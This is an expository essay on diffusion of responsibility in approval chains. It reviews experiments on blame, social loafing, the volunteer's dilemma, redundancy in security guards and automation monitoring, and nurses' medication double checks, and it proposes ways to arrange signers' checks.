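Bartling, Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy (2015) had three people vote in turn on whether to split money equally with three recipients or keep most of it, with the majority deciding. Recipients could punish each voter separately, and they punished the pivotal voter most. Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, repeated the experiment with 270 participants, but preselected one of the options and, in some sessions, used participants' school-leaving grades to determine who got to vote. The pivotal voter no longer stood out, and recipients instead more heavily punished the first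 person to choose the unequal split. Kraus does not regard this as a failed replication in the narrow sense, because the design was different, and she notes that Bhatia and others reproduced the original result in larger groups in 2024.

"Punish the pivotal one" does not single anyone out in a chain that needs every signature. People might instead punish the last signer, whose signature completed the approval, or the first, as Kraus's participants did. Kraus also describes an experiment by Duch and others in which participants mostly punished the person who had both proposed the division and held the most votes. They did not reliably punish people for holding a veto, which is the power each signer has. If these patterns carry over, someone in the middle of a chain who neither proposed the release nor gave final approval, like the safety reviewer, can expect the least blame. Nobody seems to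 have tested this directly.

### Feeling less in control

Sharing a decision may also weaken people's *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling their actions and, through them, events. Frederike Beyer and colleagues (2017) had people stop a rolling marble before it crashed, either alone or with another player who could also stop it. Stopping it later lost them fewer points but made a crash more likely. When the other player was present, people reported less control over the result, even on trials where they had stopped the marble themselves. Their brain responses to the result were also weaker.

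A similar task used an expanding shape and a virtual partner called Bobby, who would step in only if the shape grew dangerously large. Participants estimated the time between the shape stopping and a tone, according to PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*. Researchers use such estimates because people tend to perceive a shorter gap when they feel they caused the effect.

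In the marble task, as in a sign-off chain, one person's action is enough to prevent the loss, so the task's structure carries over better than that of the mouse experiment. Its measure carries over less easily, because feeling slightly less control over a marble is very different from approving a release that one believes to be dangerous.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied people overseeing a machine. Their 274 participants watched ten flights by a delivery drone and had seven seconds to choose an action when the drone got into trouble. A simulated AI system removed any actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one of the original six. Participants could also reject every action. On the last flight, all the actions led to a crash, and participants then rated their own moral responsibility.

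Overseers with one available action felt less responsible than those with more. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had understood less. There was no significant difference between having two, four and six actions. These are the overseers' own judgments, so they do not show whether outsiders would blame them less. Participants rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone.

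The result suggests that even a choice between two options can preserve a sense of responsibility, as long as both options are real. If an automated review has already rated a release as safe, and refusing would only send the form to someone else, a signer who can formally approve or refuse is in a position closer to that of the participants with one button. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such pseudo-choices.

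Approving in a meeting may reduce the discomfort further. Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) summarises a study in which Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami compared individual and group answers to moral dilemmas. Groups that reached a consensus were more willing to accept harm for a greater benefit, and people felt less stressed after answering together. Discussion did not change members' private views, so they had consented to a judgment they did not necessarily hold. Accepting harm for a greater benefit may be right in some dilemmas, but a record of unanimous approval from such a meeting is poor evidence that each member would have approved alone.

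### How far this applies to real approvals

Most participants in these experiments were students playing anonymously for a few euros or dollars. Falk and colleagues paid people in sealed envelopes outside the room so that nobody could tell what they had chosen. A signer puts her name on a record and may lose her job or face a court if people die, which should make her more reluctant than a student to approve something harmful. But she may also have far more than €10 to gain from an approval, and the harm is usually possible rather than certain, so she can more easily persuade herself that it won't happen.

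An article republished by Naked Capitalism (2019) compared individuals with groups of three among 1,679 adolescents in Uganda and 630 in Slovakia. Its headline conclusion is that joining a group makes people nastier to outsiders. The effect does not seem to be limited to Western university students, although these participants were also not safety engineers.

Strong norms may protect against diffusion of responsibility. Campos-Mercade describes an experiment by Bartling and Özdemir, similar in design to the one with the mice, in which people decided whether to help fund an operation for leprosy patients in India. People in groups were no less likely to donate. Bartling and Özdemir suggest that "someone else would do it anyway" loses its appeal when people feel strongly enough that the act is wrong. A profession may have the same protection if it treats signing off a known hazard as disgraceful,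 but probably not if it treats doing so as a commercial judgment.

I would put most weight on the evidence that people respond to whether they think refusing will work, because Falk and colleagues found this in two settings and Gee and colleagues confirmed it with beliefs fixed in advance.

A designer can test for this by asking each signer privately how likely the release would be to go ahead if she refused, and whether she would have approved it as the only signer. In a chain where every signature is required, the first answer should be close to zero. Signers who give much higher figures do not believe they have a veto, so they can use the excuse from the mouse experiment. Signers who believe in their veto but would not have approved alone are more like the pairs in the experiment by Dana and colleagues, and making refusals more secure will not be enough. Written reservations attached to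 a signature deserve the same attention, because they show that somebody saw a problem and signed anyway.

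## Calculating what another signature adds

In theory, another signature makes an approval chain much safer. If each of *n* signers catches a given defect with probability *p*, the chain catches it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the formula Darley and Latané used for bystanders. With *p* at 80%, one signer misses 20% of defects, two together miss 4% and three miss 0.8%. Engineers apply the same rule to backup parts. In *When Failure is an Option*, a study of backup systems in aviation, Downer (2009) gives the example of a part with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. Two such parts have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing.

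The rule assumes that the signers' errors are independent, so the next signer is as likely to find a defect that an earlier signer missed as any other defect. It also assumes that people check as well in a group as they do alone, which social loafing makes doubtful.

### How far two signers can ease off

Suppose the engineer and the reviewer get the same file on the same day. Either would catch a defect with probability *p* as the only signer, but because they share the job, each now catches it with a lower probability, *q*. Together they miss it with probability (1 − *q*)². They do exactly as well as one careful signer when

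(1 − *q*)² = 1 − *p*, which gives *q* = 1 − √(1 − *p*).

| Detection rate when signing alone | Break-even rate for each of two signers | Fall that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 41% |
| 80% | 55% | 31% |
| 95% | 78% | 18% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

The better signers are at catching defects, the less a second one adds, and the less their effort can drop before that gain is lost. Two signers who each catch 50% of defects catch 75% between them, 25 points more than one alone. If each catches 95%, the second adds less than 5 points, and a modest drop in effort cancels that gain.

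The comparison reverses when measured by misses. A signer who catches 95% reaches break-even when her miss rate rises from 5% to 22%, more than fourfold. One who catches 80% reaches it when hers rises from 20% to 45%, just over double. Adding a signature is therefore riskier with good checkers if sharing the work cuts everyone's detection rate by the same proportion, but less risky with them if it multiplies everyone's misses by the same factor.

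Longer chains can tolerate more loafing. For *n* signers who would each catch a share *p* of errors alone, the break-even rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). Five signers who would each catch 80% alone could therefore drop to 28% each before one careful signer did better.

### When one signer follows another

When two people sign in sequence, they have different reasons to check less carefully, so each needs a separate detection rate. Suppose the engineer signs first and still catches 80% of defects, but the reviewer trusts her and catches only 40% of those she missed. Together they catch 88%, which is 8 percentage points more than the engineer alone. This is half the 16-point gain expected if the reviewer also caught 80% of the defects the engineer missed.

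Suppose the engineer also relies on the reviewer and catches only 60% of defects, while the reviewer still catches 40% of the rest. Detection falls to 76%, so the two together catch fewer defects than one of them would have caught alone.

The difference comes entirely from how carefully the engineer checks. If she works as she would have worked alone, even a cursory second check can only help. If she starts relying on a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors she misses, she must still catch more than about 67% of errors herself for the pair to beat one careful signer. The designer of an approval chain who suspects that later signatures are perfunctory should therefore look most closely at the earlier signers.

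### When people choose how hard to check

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team in which each checker chooses her own effort. Everyone suffers the same punishment if an error gets through, and each person weighs that risk against the effort of checking. An extra colleague makes the punishment less likely, so everyone checks less carefully. In the model, each person's miss rate always rises as the team grows.

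Adding a checker can raise or lower the team's miss rate. Cheng's condition, restated in terms of miss rates, is that another checker helps if each further halving of a person's miss rate takes more effort than the last. If every halving takes the same effort, adding people leaves the team's miss rate unchanged. A lone signer who misses 20% of defects is then replaced by two who miss 45% each, which is the break-even case again. If later halvings take less effort than earlier ones, adding people makes the team worse.

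Proofreading probably fits the favourable case, since the obvious mistakes turn up quickly and the last few take hours. But if a signer needs two days to learn how a system works before she can find anything, her review is closer to the unfavourable case.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In the extreme case, a signer either does a thorough check or does nothing useful. Diekmann (1985) analysed a game with this structure in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. The whole group benefits if at least one member takes on a burden, but everyone would prefer that somebody else did it, and if nobody does, they all lose.

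This calculation assumes for now that one thorough check always catches the defect. *k* is a signer's private cost of checking divided by the loss she expects if nobody checks. If she values the time a check takes at €1,000 and expects to lose €10,000 from an unchecked release, *k* is 0.1. A sole signer always checks, because the check costs her less than the loss.

With colleagues, her check matters only if none of them checks. Suppose everyone checks with the same probability *x*. The chance that all *n* − 1 others skip it is (1 − *x*)^(*n* − 1). If that is greater than *k*, she should check, and if it is smaller, she should leave it to them. The situation is stable only when the two are equal, which gives

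- each signer's chance of checking: *x* = 1 − *k*^(1/(*n* − 1))
- the chance that nobody checks: *k*^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

This is the symmetric equilibrium, meaning that everyone behaves alike and nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour. For *k* = 0.1:

| Signers | Chance that each one checks | Average number who check | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0% |
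| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 2.1 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 5.6% |

Adding signers beyond the second hardly raises the average number of checks, while the chance that nobody checks keeps rising towards 10%. That chance is much higher when checking is more burdensome. At *k* = 0.5, nobody checks in 25% of cases with two signers and 42% with five. In Campos-Mercade's model, the same formula applies to a group in which everyone would act if alone.

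The assumption that one check always works makes extra signers look worse than they are. If a check catches the defect only with probability *p*, a second check is worth something even when the first takes place. The equilibrium condition becomes *k* = *p*(1 − *px*)^(*n* − 1), unless checking is worthwhile even when everyone else checks, in which case they all do. With *k* still at 0.1, defects get through at these rates:

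| Signers | If a check catches 80% of defects | If a check catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 6.0% |

Two signers do best in both columns. Five do far better than one when checks are mediocre, but slightly worse when checks are excellent.

### Choosing one person to check

The game also has *n* equilibria in which exactly one person volunteers and no one leaves the choice to chance (Kopányi-Peuker 2018, *Yes, I'll do it*). If everyone expects the reviewer to check, the engineer and the executive have no reason to check too. The reviewer knows that they won't, so he checks, because he would lose more from an unchecked release than from checking.

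Designating one checker is better than the symmetric arrangement. Diekmann pointed out that the symmetric equilibrium has very low payoffs. Each signer is indifferent between checking and not checking, so on average she does no better than if she always checked and bore the full cost herself. With a designated checker, one person always checks and bears that cost, and the others bear none.

The difficulty is agreeing on who will check. Strangers who decide once and cannot talk have no way to agree, but a company can assign the job, and some laws designate a person. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018), in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, argue that groups whose members differ can also avoid the problem. If the engineer can check in an hour what would take the executive a week, all three signers can guess that the job is the engineer's.

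When only one signer has the job of checking, the work gets one check, however many people sign. If each check catches 80% of defects, one check lets 20% through and two let 4% through. A designer who wants a second check has to assign it to someone too.

### How people behave in the game

The symmetric equilibrium predicts that in larger groups each person volunteers less often and the group is more likely to have no volunteer. According to a brief summary of the research in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the prediction about individuals but typically not the one about groups.

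In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) studied groups of 2 to 12 and found that people volunteered less in larger groups, but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer. They explain this with a model in which people's choices vary randomly. Someone who would do slightly better by holding back sometimes volunteers anyway, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

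Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups. Her 648 participants played once, for a benefit of €10 each, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. At the lower cost, the formula predicts that 29% of people will volunteer in a group of 3 and fewer than 1% in a group of 103. The actual figures were 31% and 21%. Only 67% of the groups of 3 had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher cost, but every group of 15 or more had at least one. In the group of 103 at the lower cost, about 22 people each paid €5 when one volunteer would have been enough. She had only one group of about 100 at each cost, so the results for the largest groups rest on very few cases.

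Campos-Mercade added time pressure in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (2020). Participants in Copenhagen watched another person's 20 points fall by one point per second, and any of them could stop the loss by paying 4 points.

| Possible helpers | Chose to help immediately | Chose never to help | Victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 28.6% | 92.9% |
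| 4 | 11.1% | 35.3% | 98.2% |

Most people in groups still meant to help, but they waited in case somebody else went first. Kopányi-Peuker describes a similar experiment by Babcock and others, in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups found one, but in around two-thirds of those, the volunteer came forward only at the last moment. A signer who hopes that a colleague will do the difficult check may likewise leave it until the deadline, when there is no time to do it properly.

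Victims did better with more helpers largely because people differ. About 30% of the Copenhagen participants never helped, and a victim whose only possible helper was one of them got no help. In the model from Campos-Mercade's Hamburg study, one person is more likely to produce help than a group only if the share of people who would act alone is higher than 1 − *k*^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). With *k* = 0.1 and five signers, that threshold is 94.4%, so five signers are more likely than one to produce at least one check if more than about 6% of potential signers would skip the check even as the only signer. Of the 80 bystander studies he reanalysed, 48 favoured the group and 32 favoured one person.

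The test closest to ordinary work found no effect of group size. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people through an online job site to rate comments for hate speech, then asked each team for a volunteer to rate another 30. If anyone volunteered, everyone on the team received a €0.90 bonus. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, and about 93% could recall their team's size afterwards. People were also more likely to volunteer if they thought somebody else would, which is the opposite of free-riding.

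The workers seem to have cared about the work. When Hillenbrand and colleagues told other workers that volunteering had no importance beyond the payment, volunteering did fall as team size increased. Signers who believe their check protects somebody may therefore behave much better than the game predicts, while those who see the form as a ritual may behave more as it predicts. But the workers were clearly asked to volunteer for a task of known length, whereas a signer can skim a file and tell herself that she has checked it.

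### Sagan's argument that redundancy can backfire

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known argument against simply adding people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear facilities, and he warned that this might make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons:

- *Common-mode error:* an added part can bring down the whole system. For example, every extra guard might be the one who is working for the terrorists.
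- *Social shirking:* guards do less because they expect others to take up the slack.
- *Overcompensation:* people who feel safer take more risks.

Common-mode error is less of a worry in a sign-off chain, because a corrupt extra signer cannot approve anything alone. Overcompensation applies more readily, because a product team that trusts its company's long approval chain might submit riskier releases.

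Don Norman applied the shirking argument to reviewers in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the mistake survived partly because there were so many reviewers. One crash isn't enough evidence that fewer would have done better. But if each of 100 reviewers had even a 5% independent chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that all of them missed it would be only 0.6%. Probably most of them never examined the switches, or they shared a blind spot.

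Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's argument depends on how much guards shirk, and that there were no public data on this. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for each guard added. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

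| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even with Sagan's numbers, a second guard helps, and the group does worse than a lone guard only once there are five or more guards. The collapse to zero comes from subtracting a fixed amount for each added guard. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because many facilities use large numbers of guards, so their operators evidently do not expect such a collapse. This is fairly weak evidence, since they could be making the mistake Sagan describes.

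Bunn also notes that greater numbers can make individuals more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. Similarly, an engineer who expects to be the only objector might speak up if a second technical signer could back her. But Bunn also warns that managers may expand a guard force by making the same people work longer hours or by hiring less carefully. A company that adds signatures without adding reviewers also gives the same people more work, and their detection rates may fall even if none of them is shirking.

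Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Shirking on its own made the extra guards inefficient and worsened the damage from infiltrators, but it did not reduce security in the long run. That last result follows largely from the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55% of normal, so a large enough force always makes up for the shirking. Ghaffarzadegan also summarises other replies to Sagan, including Yellman's view that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls. Apostolakis questioned whether guards count as redundant at all, since one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. The same doubt applies to signers who each examine a different part of a release.

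A company can't use these models alone to work out where it is on the curve. Bunn suggested comparing how guard forces of different sizes perform in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already carry out. He warned that these tests may not reveal shirking, because guards know when they are happening. A company could plant known defects in some of its files without warning the signers, then send some of those files to one signer and others to the whole chain. It would remove the planted defects before release and compare each signer's detection rate when signing alone and when signing as part of the chain. These rates are the *p* and *q* of the break-even formula.

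## Arranging the checks so that one signer does not lean on another

A designer usually has little control over how conscientious the signers are, but can decide what each one sees and when. The designer also chooses whether signers approve in parallel or in sequence, whether later signers see earlier verdicts, what signers may tell each other before they finish, and whether each one examines the whole release or only part of it. Psychologists in Berlin have tested some of these choices in simulated control rooms and factories, and other researchers have watched nurses double-check thousands of medication doses. In both settings, a second check often adds much less than people expect, although a few arrangements recover most of the shortfall.

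### What makes a check independent

In an *independent check*, each checker does the whole task without information from the other. In a *primed check*, the first checker tells the second something that may influence the second's verdict. A nurse who holds up a syringe, names the drug and dose, and asks a colleague to confirm them has primed the colleague, who may then miss that the doctor ordered something else. A *blind check* is made without seeing the previous checker's verdict, but it can still be primed. For example, the safety reviewer may not know whether the engineer has signed but may have read her covering note, which describes the release as a minor update.

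Workplaces use the names for different kinds of checks loosely. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) collects the definitions used in high-hazard industries. In "independent verification", someone confirms the state of a component or document at a different time and place from the person who did the work. In "peer-checking", two people together agree on an action before one of them takes it. Unlike peer-checking, which can prevent an error, independent verification can only reveal one, so it helps only if there is still time to fix the error. A reviewer who gets the file the evening before a release may be fully independent but too late for any corrections to be made.

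Watson and Sides also describe a review of checking at a British nuclear operator. Staff understood the key terms differently, two-person checks had become a superficial routine, and people assumed that somebody else would spot any errors. The routine checks had also lowered the staff's regard for safety-critical checks, especially independent verification. A token signature can therefore waste time and also lead people to take other signatures less seriously.

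### Two people watching the same process

The Berlin experiments on parallel checking used a simulated chemical plant. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) gave 36 people, nearly all students, three jobs to do at once. They ordered chemicals by doing mental arithmetic, exchanged coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two raw readings, and the computer logged every click. Some participants did all of this alone. Others did the monitoring with a partner, who checked the same 144 diagnoses at the next workstation, behind a partition. They knew that only the team's result would count.

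People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner each checked 85. Together, the two partners covered 125, but the difference from 112 was small enough to be due to chance. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with partners checked slightly less. The session lasted only 48 minutes, so the gap might widen over a working year. Both groups reported about the same level of motivation.

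The automated system never failed in that experiment, so the experiment measured checking but not the detection of failures. Cymek then measured both in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who worked with a partner and expected no individual feedback checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The pair together did no better than one person. The break-even formula predicts roughly this result for good checkers, because if someone working alone would catch 89% of failures, a 25% fall cancels the benefit of a second person.

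Another group also worked with partners, but expected feedback on their individual performance afterward. They checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reported an earlier experiment with the same three groups and 46 participants, in which expecting feedback also reduced loafing. According to Cymek and colleagues, Domeinski and others had found loafing in 2007, but people working alone in that study had checked almost everything, which left little room for a pair to do better.

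Individual feedback is therefore the best-supported remedy for loafing in parallel checks. It also takes little effort, because the promise of feedback was enough to change the participants' behaviour. But they only had to believe that promise for one session. Signers who hear every year that someone will assess their reviews, and never receive an assessment, will presumably stop believing it. The feedback also has to be about each signer's own work, because telling three signers that their chain missed a defect gives them the same kind of team result that failed to motivate people in Berlin.

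### One person inspecting after another

Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied people who checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a later study from the same university, reports that second inspectors gradually checked less often when they saw that their predecessor hardly ever made a mistake. They then missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone. Inspectors who could not see the earlier verdict did not start checking less often. Even when the verdicts were visible, two inspections caught more defects than one.

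That last result looks inconsistent with the parallel experiments, where the second person's contribution vanished, probably because a different number of people eased off. When two people monitor a system at the same time, each knows the other is there, so both do less, and their combined losses can cancel the benefit of having a second person. When the later inspector in a sequence relies on the earlier one, the earlier inspection is already done. If it was careful, anything the later inspector notices still helps, even if he is barely paying attention. This protection disappears if the earlier inspector also relaxes because he knows somebody else will look.

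*Lean back or lean in?* replaced the human first checker with a robot arm, whose effort cannot slacken. Students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with a mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board they uncovered. Some students worked alone. Others received boards on which the robot had apparently already marked the defects. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 images but missed five in the last 80.

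Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it, and said they had tried hard. The researchers suspect that the students with the robot looked over the boards but processed less of what they saw.

The human check was still useful. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, or 95%, while students working alone found about 80%. The robot's human partners added 3.3 defects on average, which raised the total to 98%. It would have been 99% if they had been as attentive as the students working alone. The evidence for loafing is weak, because it comes from 42 students and five defects, and the difference would narrowly miss the usual standard of significance in a two-sided test.

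It may also have a cause other than shared responsibility. Students working alone had dozens of defects to find in the first 240 images, while those following the robot had no unmarked defects to find. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) say in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that researchers have also found this effect among radiologists and airport screeners. The executive who signs last is in the same position, because if the engineer and the reviewer are good, nearly every file that reaches her is clean. She may become worse at spotting the exception even if she feels fully responsible for it. Hiding the earlier verdicts would not fix that, because the files would be just as clean.

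A signer who cannot see her colleagues' notes may spend hours rediscovering what they already know. The company can avoid most of this repeated work by having each signer record her findings and a provisional verdict before she can see anyone else's. She can then change her mind, but both versions stay on file.

### Double checks on hospital wards

Hospitals are a good place to see how such rules work in practice. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and others observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in a Sydney hospital. A reviewer compared each dose with the patient's record without knowing how the nurses had checked it. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and gave nurses step-by-step instructions, including not to tell each other what they expected to find.

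Only 36 of those doses (1.0%) received an independent check. Another 3,296 (92.5%) received a primed check, and 231 (6.5%) received an incomplete check or none. Anyone auditing the signatures would have concluded that the nurses followed the policy more than 90% of the time.

The double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100 and the others had 71. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the plausible range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. This does not show that primed checks do nothing, because the comparison group contained only those 231 doses. The researchers also counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except mistakes in timing, as an error. Some of these departures may have been habits shared across the ward, which a second nurse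 would not have noticed even if she looked carefully.

Double-checking was optional for the remaining 1,577 doses, and nurses chose it for 416. Those 416 doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and the odds of an error were 29% lower after adjustment. That could mean checks work better when people want them. A nurse who asks for help usually has a particular doubt, which gives her colleague something to look for.

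But these checks were not assigned at random. Nurses doing several tasks at once were less likely to ask for one, and more careful nurses may have been more likely to. The researchers could adjust for multitasking, but they had no measure of conscientiousness. Selection could also have made voluntary checks look less useful than they are, because nurses with less than two years' experience asked most often, perhaps about doses that worried them. The safest lesson for a sign-off chain is to let signers request an extra check on a specific point without having to justify it.

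Other hospital studies are inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 of them and rated three as good. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses complied. Only three of the 13 said whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so a designer cannot learn from most of these studies which kind succeeded or failed. An older study, described in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, but its authors doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

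Two-person checks have no better record outside hospitals. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine studies covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. None found that two people detected more errors than one. Most of the studies were of only fair quality, and small experiments can easily miss a modest benefit, as the 125 and 112 checks in Berlin illustrate.

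The clearest favourable result comes from a simulation of patient care. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, planted errors and assigned pairs of nurses to single or double checks. About a third of the double-checking pairs identified the errors, compared with 9% of the single-checking pairs. Double-checking helped, but most pairs who did it still missed the errors. In some of them, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured her. A second signer can talk a colleague out of a correct suspicion, which is another reason to have both write down what they found before they confer.

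### What happened when researchers enforced independence

Since nurses rarely check independently on the wards, observing them cannot show whether independent checks would work. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this question, which Westbrook and her colleagues published in March 2026. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations, with two nurses in each. Each pair used single checks for some sets of medicines and independent double checks for others, in random order. The researchers created 640 opportunities to detect an error across 1,160 doses.

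| Nurses | Errors caught with a single check | Errors caught with an independent double check | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

Independent double-checking helped overall, and all of the benefit came from the experienced nurses. Pairs of experienced nurses came close to catching 86% of the errors, the rate expected if each nurse had worked as carefully as she or he did alone and their mistakes had been unrelated. Pairs of less experienced nurses caught only 67%, although the same calculation gives 93% for them.

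Part of the reason was social loafing by the nurse who checked first. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in an independent double check. An independent procedure keeps the second nurse from copying the first, but the first nurse still knows that someone will check after her. The trial therefore found loafing in the first check, where it does the most harm in a sequence. In the three-person chain, hiding the engineer's verdict from the reviewer keeps the reviewer from relying on it, but the engineer may still be tempted to rely on the reviewer.

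The gap between the two groups may have other causes. The experienced nurses did worse than the others when checking alone, which left more errors for a colleague to catch. Unlike a ward, the simulation had more than one planted error for every two doses, so the nurses had constant reminders that errors existed and never had to stay alert through a hundred error-free checks.

Westbrook draws a harsher conclusion from the trial. She says nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. That figure must refer to each nurse's own detection, because the pairs as a whole caught more. Her case for ending mandatory double checks is stronger on practicality. The nurses overwhelmingly told her team that they could not do independent checks on a busy ward. She also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double-checking. Reported errors, deaths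 and lengths of stay did not rise over 40 months and 4,417 patients. Reported errors are a poor measure, though, since a nurse cannot report a mistake that nobody noticed.

Independent checking also did well in a test outside hospitals. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2026) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently identified these trains more accurately than pairs who checked together. Interruptions were not associated with performance, although people often blame them for failed checks. The experiment supports keeping the checks separate if a company uses two checkers. It does not establish that adding the second checker is worthwhile, because it only compared two ways of using one.

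### Whole files or separate parts

In nearly all of these experiments both people did the same task, so there is little direct evidence about dividing the work. Earlier studies of effort suggest that people try harder when nobody else can make up for their lack of effort, but dividing the work leaves each part with a single check. In the rail experiment, people were more accurate at matching one piece of information against another than at tasks that required critical analysis, so a second check may be most needed for analysis. For a software release, confirming that the version number is the one the testers approved is matching, while deciding whether the test results are good enough is analysis. A computer can often do the matching, so the signers can spend their time on the analysis.

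A British study is trying an arrangement between a shared check and a divided one. *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to make single-checking the default in six clinical services across three hospital trusts. Newly qualified and temporary nurses would be encouraged to use a "supported single check", in which a nurse prepares and checks the medicine alone but briefly consults a colleague about one specific element, such as a complex calculation. The nurse keeps the whole task, and the colleague knows exactly what to examine. The study is meant to find out whether wards can make the change. It has no randomised comparison, so it will give little evidence on whether the change is safe.

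For the three-person release, the findings so far point to a mixed arrangement. The engineer alone would examine most of the code and the reviewer alone most of the hazard analysis, and the company would tell each of them plainly that nobody else will examine those parts. Both would separately examine the few failures that could kill someone, and record their findings before seeing each other's. The executive, who cannot usefully repeat either technical check, would receive both records side by side. Her own task would be to look for disagreements and gaps, which she could not do by trusting that the other two had been thorough.

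This arrangement gives up some protection on the less dangerous parts of the release. It would also be a bad choice for a company with weak engineers, because the code would depend on one of them. In either case, a second full check is worth more than the extra motivation a signer gets from being solely responsible.

### Finding out whether signers check

Adopting any of these arrangements doesn't ensure that people follow it, as the Sydney hospital's 1% figure shows. To check, a company can look at records, how long signers take, how often they refuse to sign, and whether they catch planted errors, though each of these measures can mislead in a different way.

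*Records of what each person examined* have to be specific, because a box marked "independently checked" shows no more than a signature does. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, warn that documenting a check does not establish that it was independent or that anybody was thinking. Reviewing 14 studies, they found reports that nurses complied more when hospitals combined training with reminders, gave continuing feedback, or audited checks through barcode systems, although few studies had evaluated these methods well. A more useful record would list the test results a signer opened, the question each was meant to answer, and anything she could not verify.

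People can catch most errors without following the checking procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, participants identified or avoided a median of six out of eight hazards but carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check. An audit of the steps alone would have given poor marks to people who did fairly well at catching hazards. Poor results would still have been a reason for concern, because only 55% of participants noticed a documented allergy.

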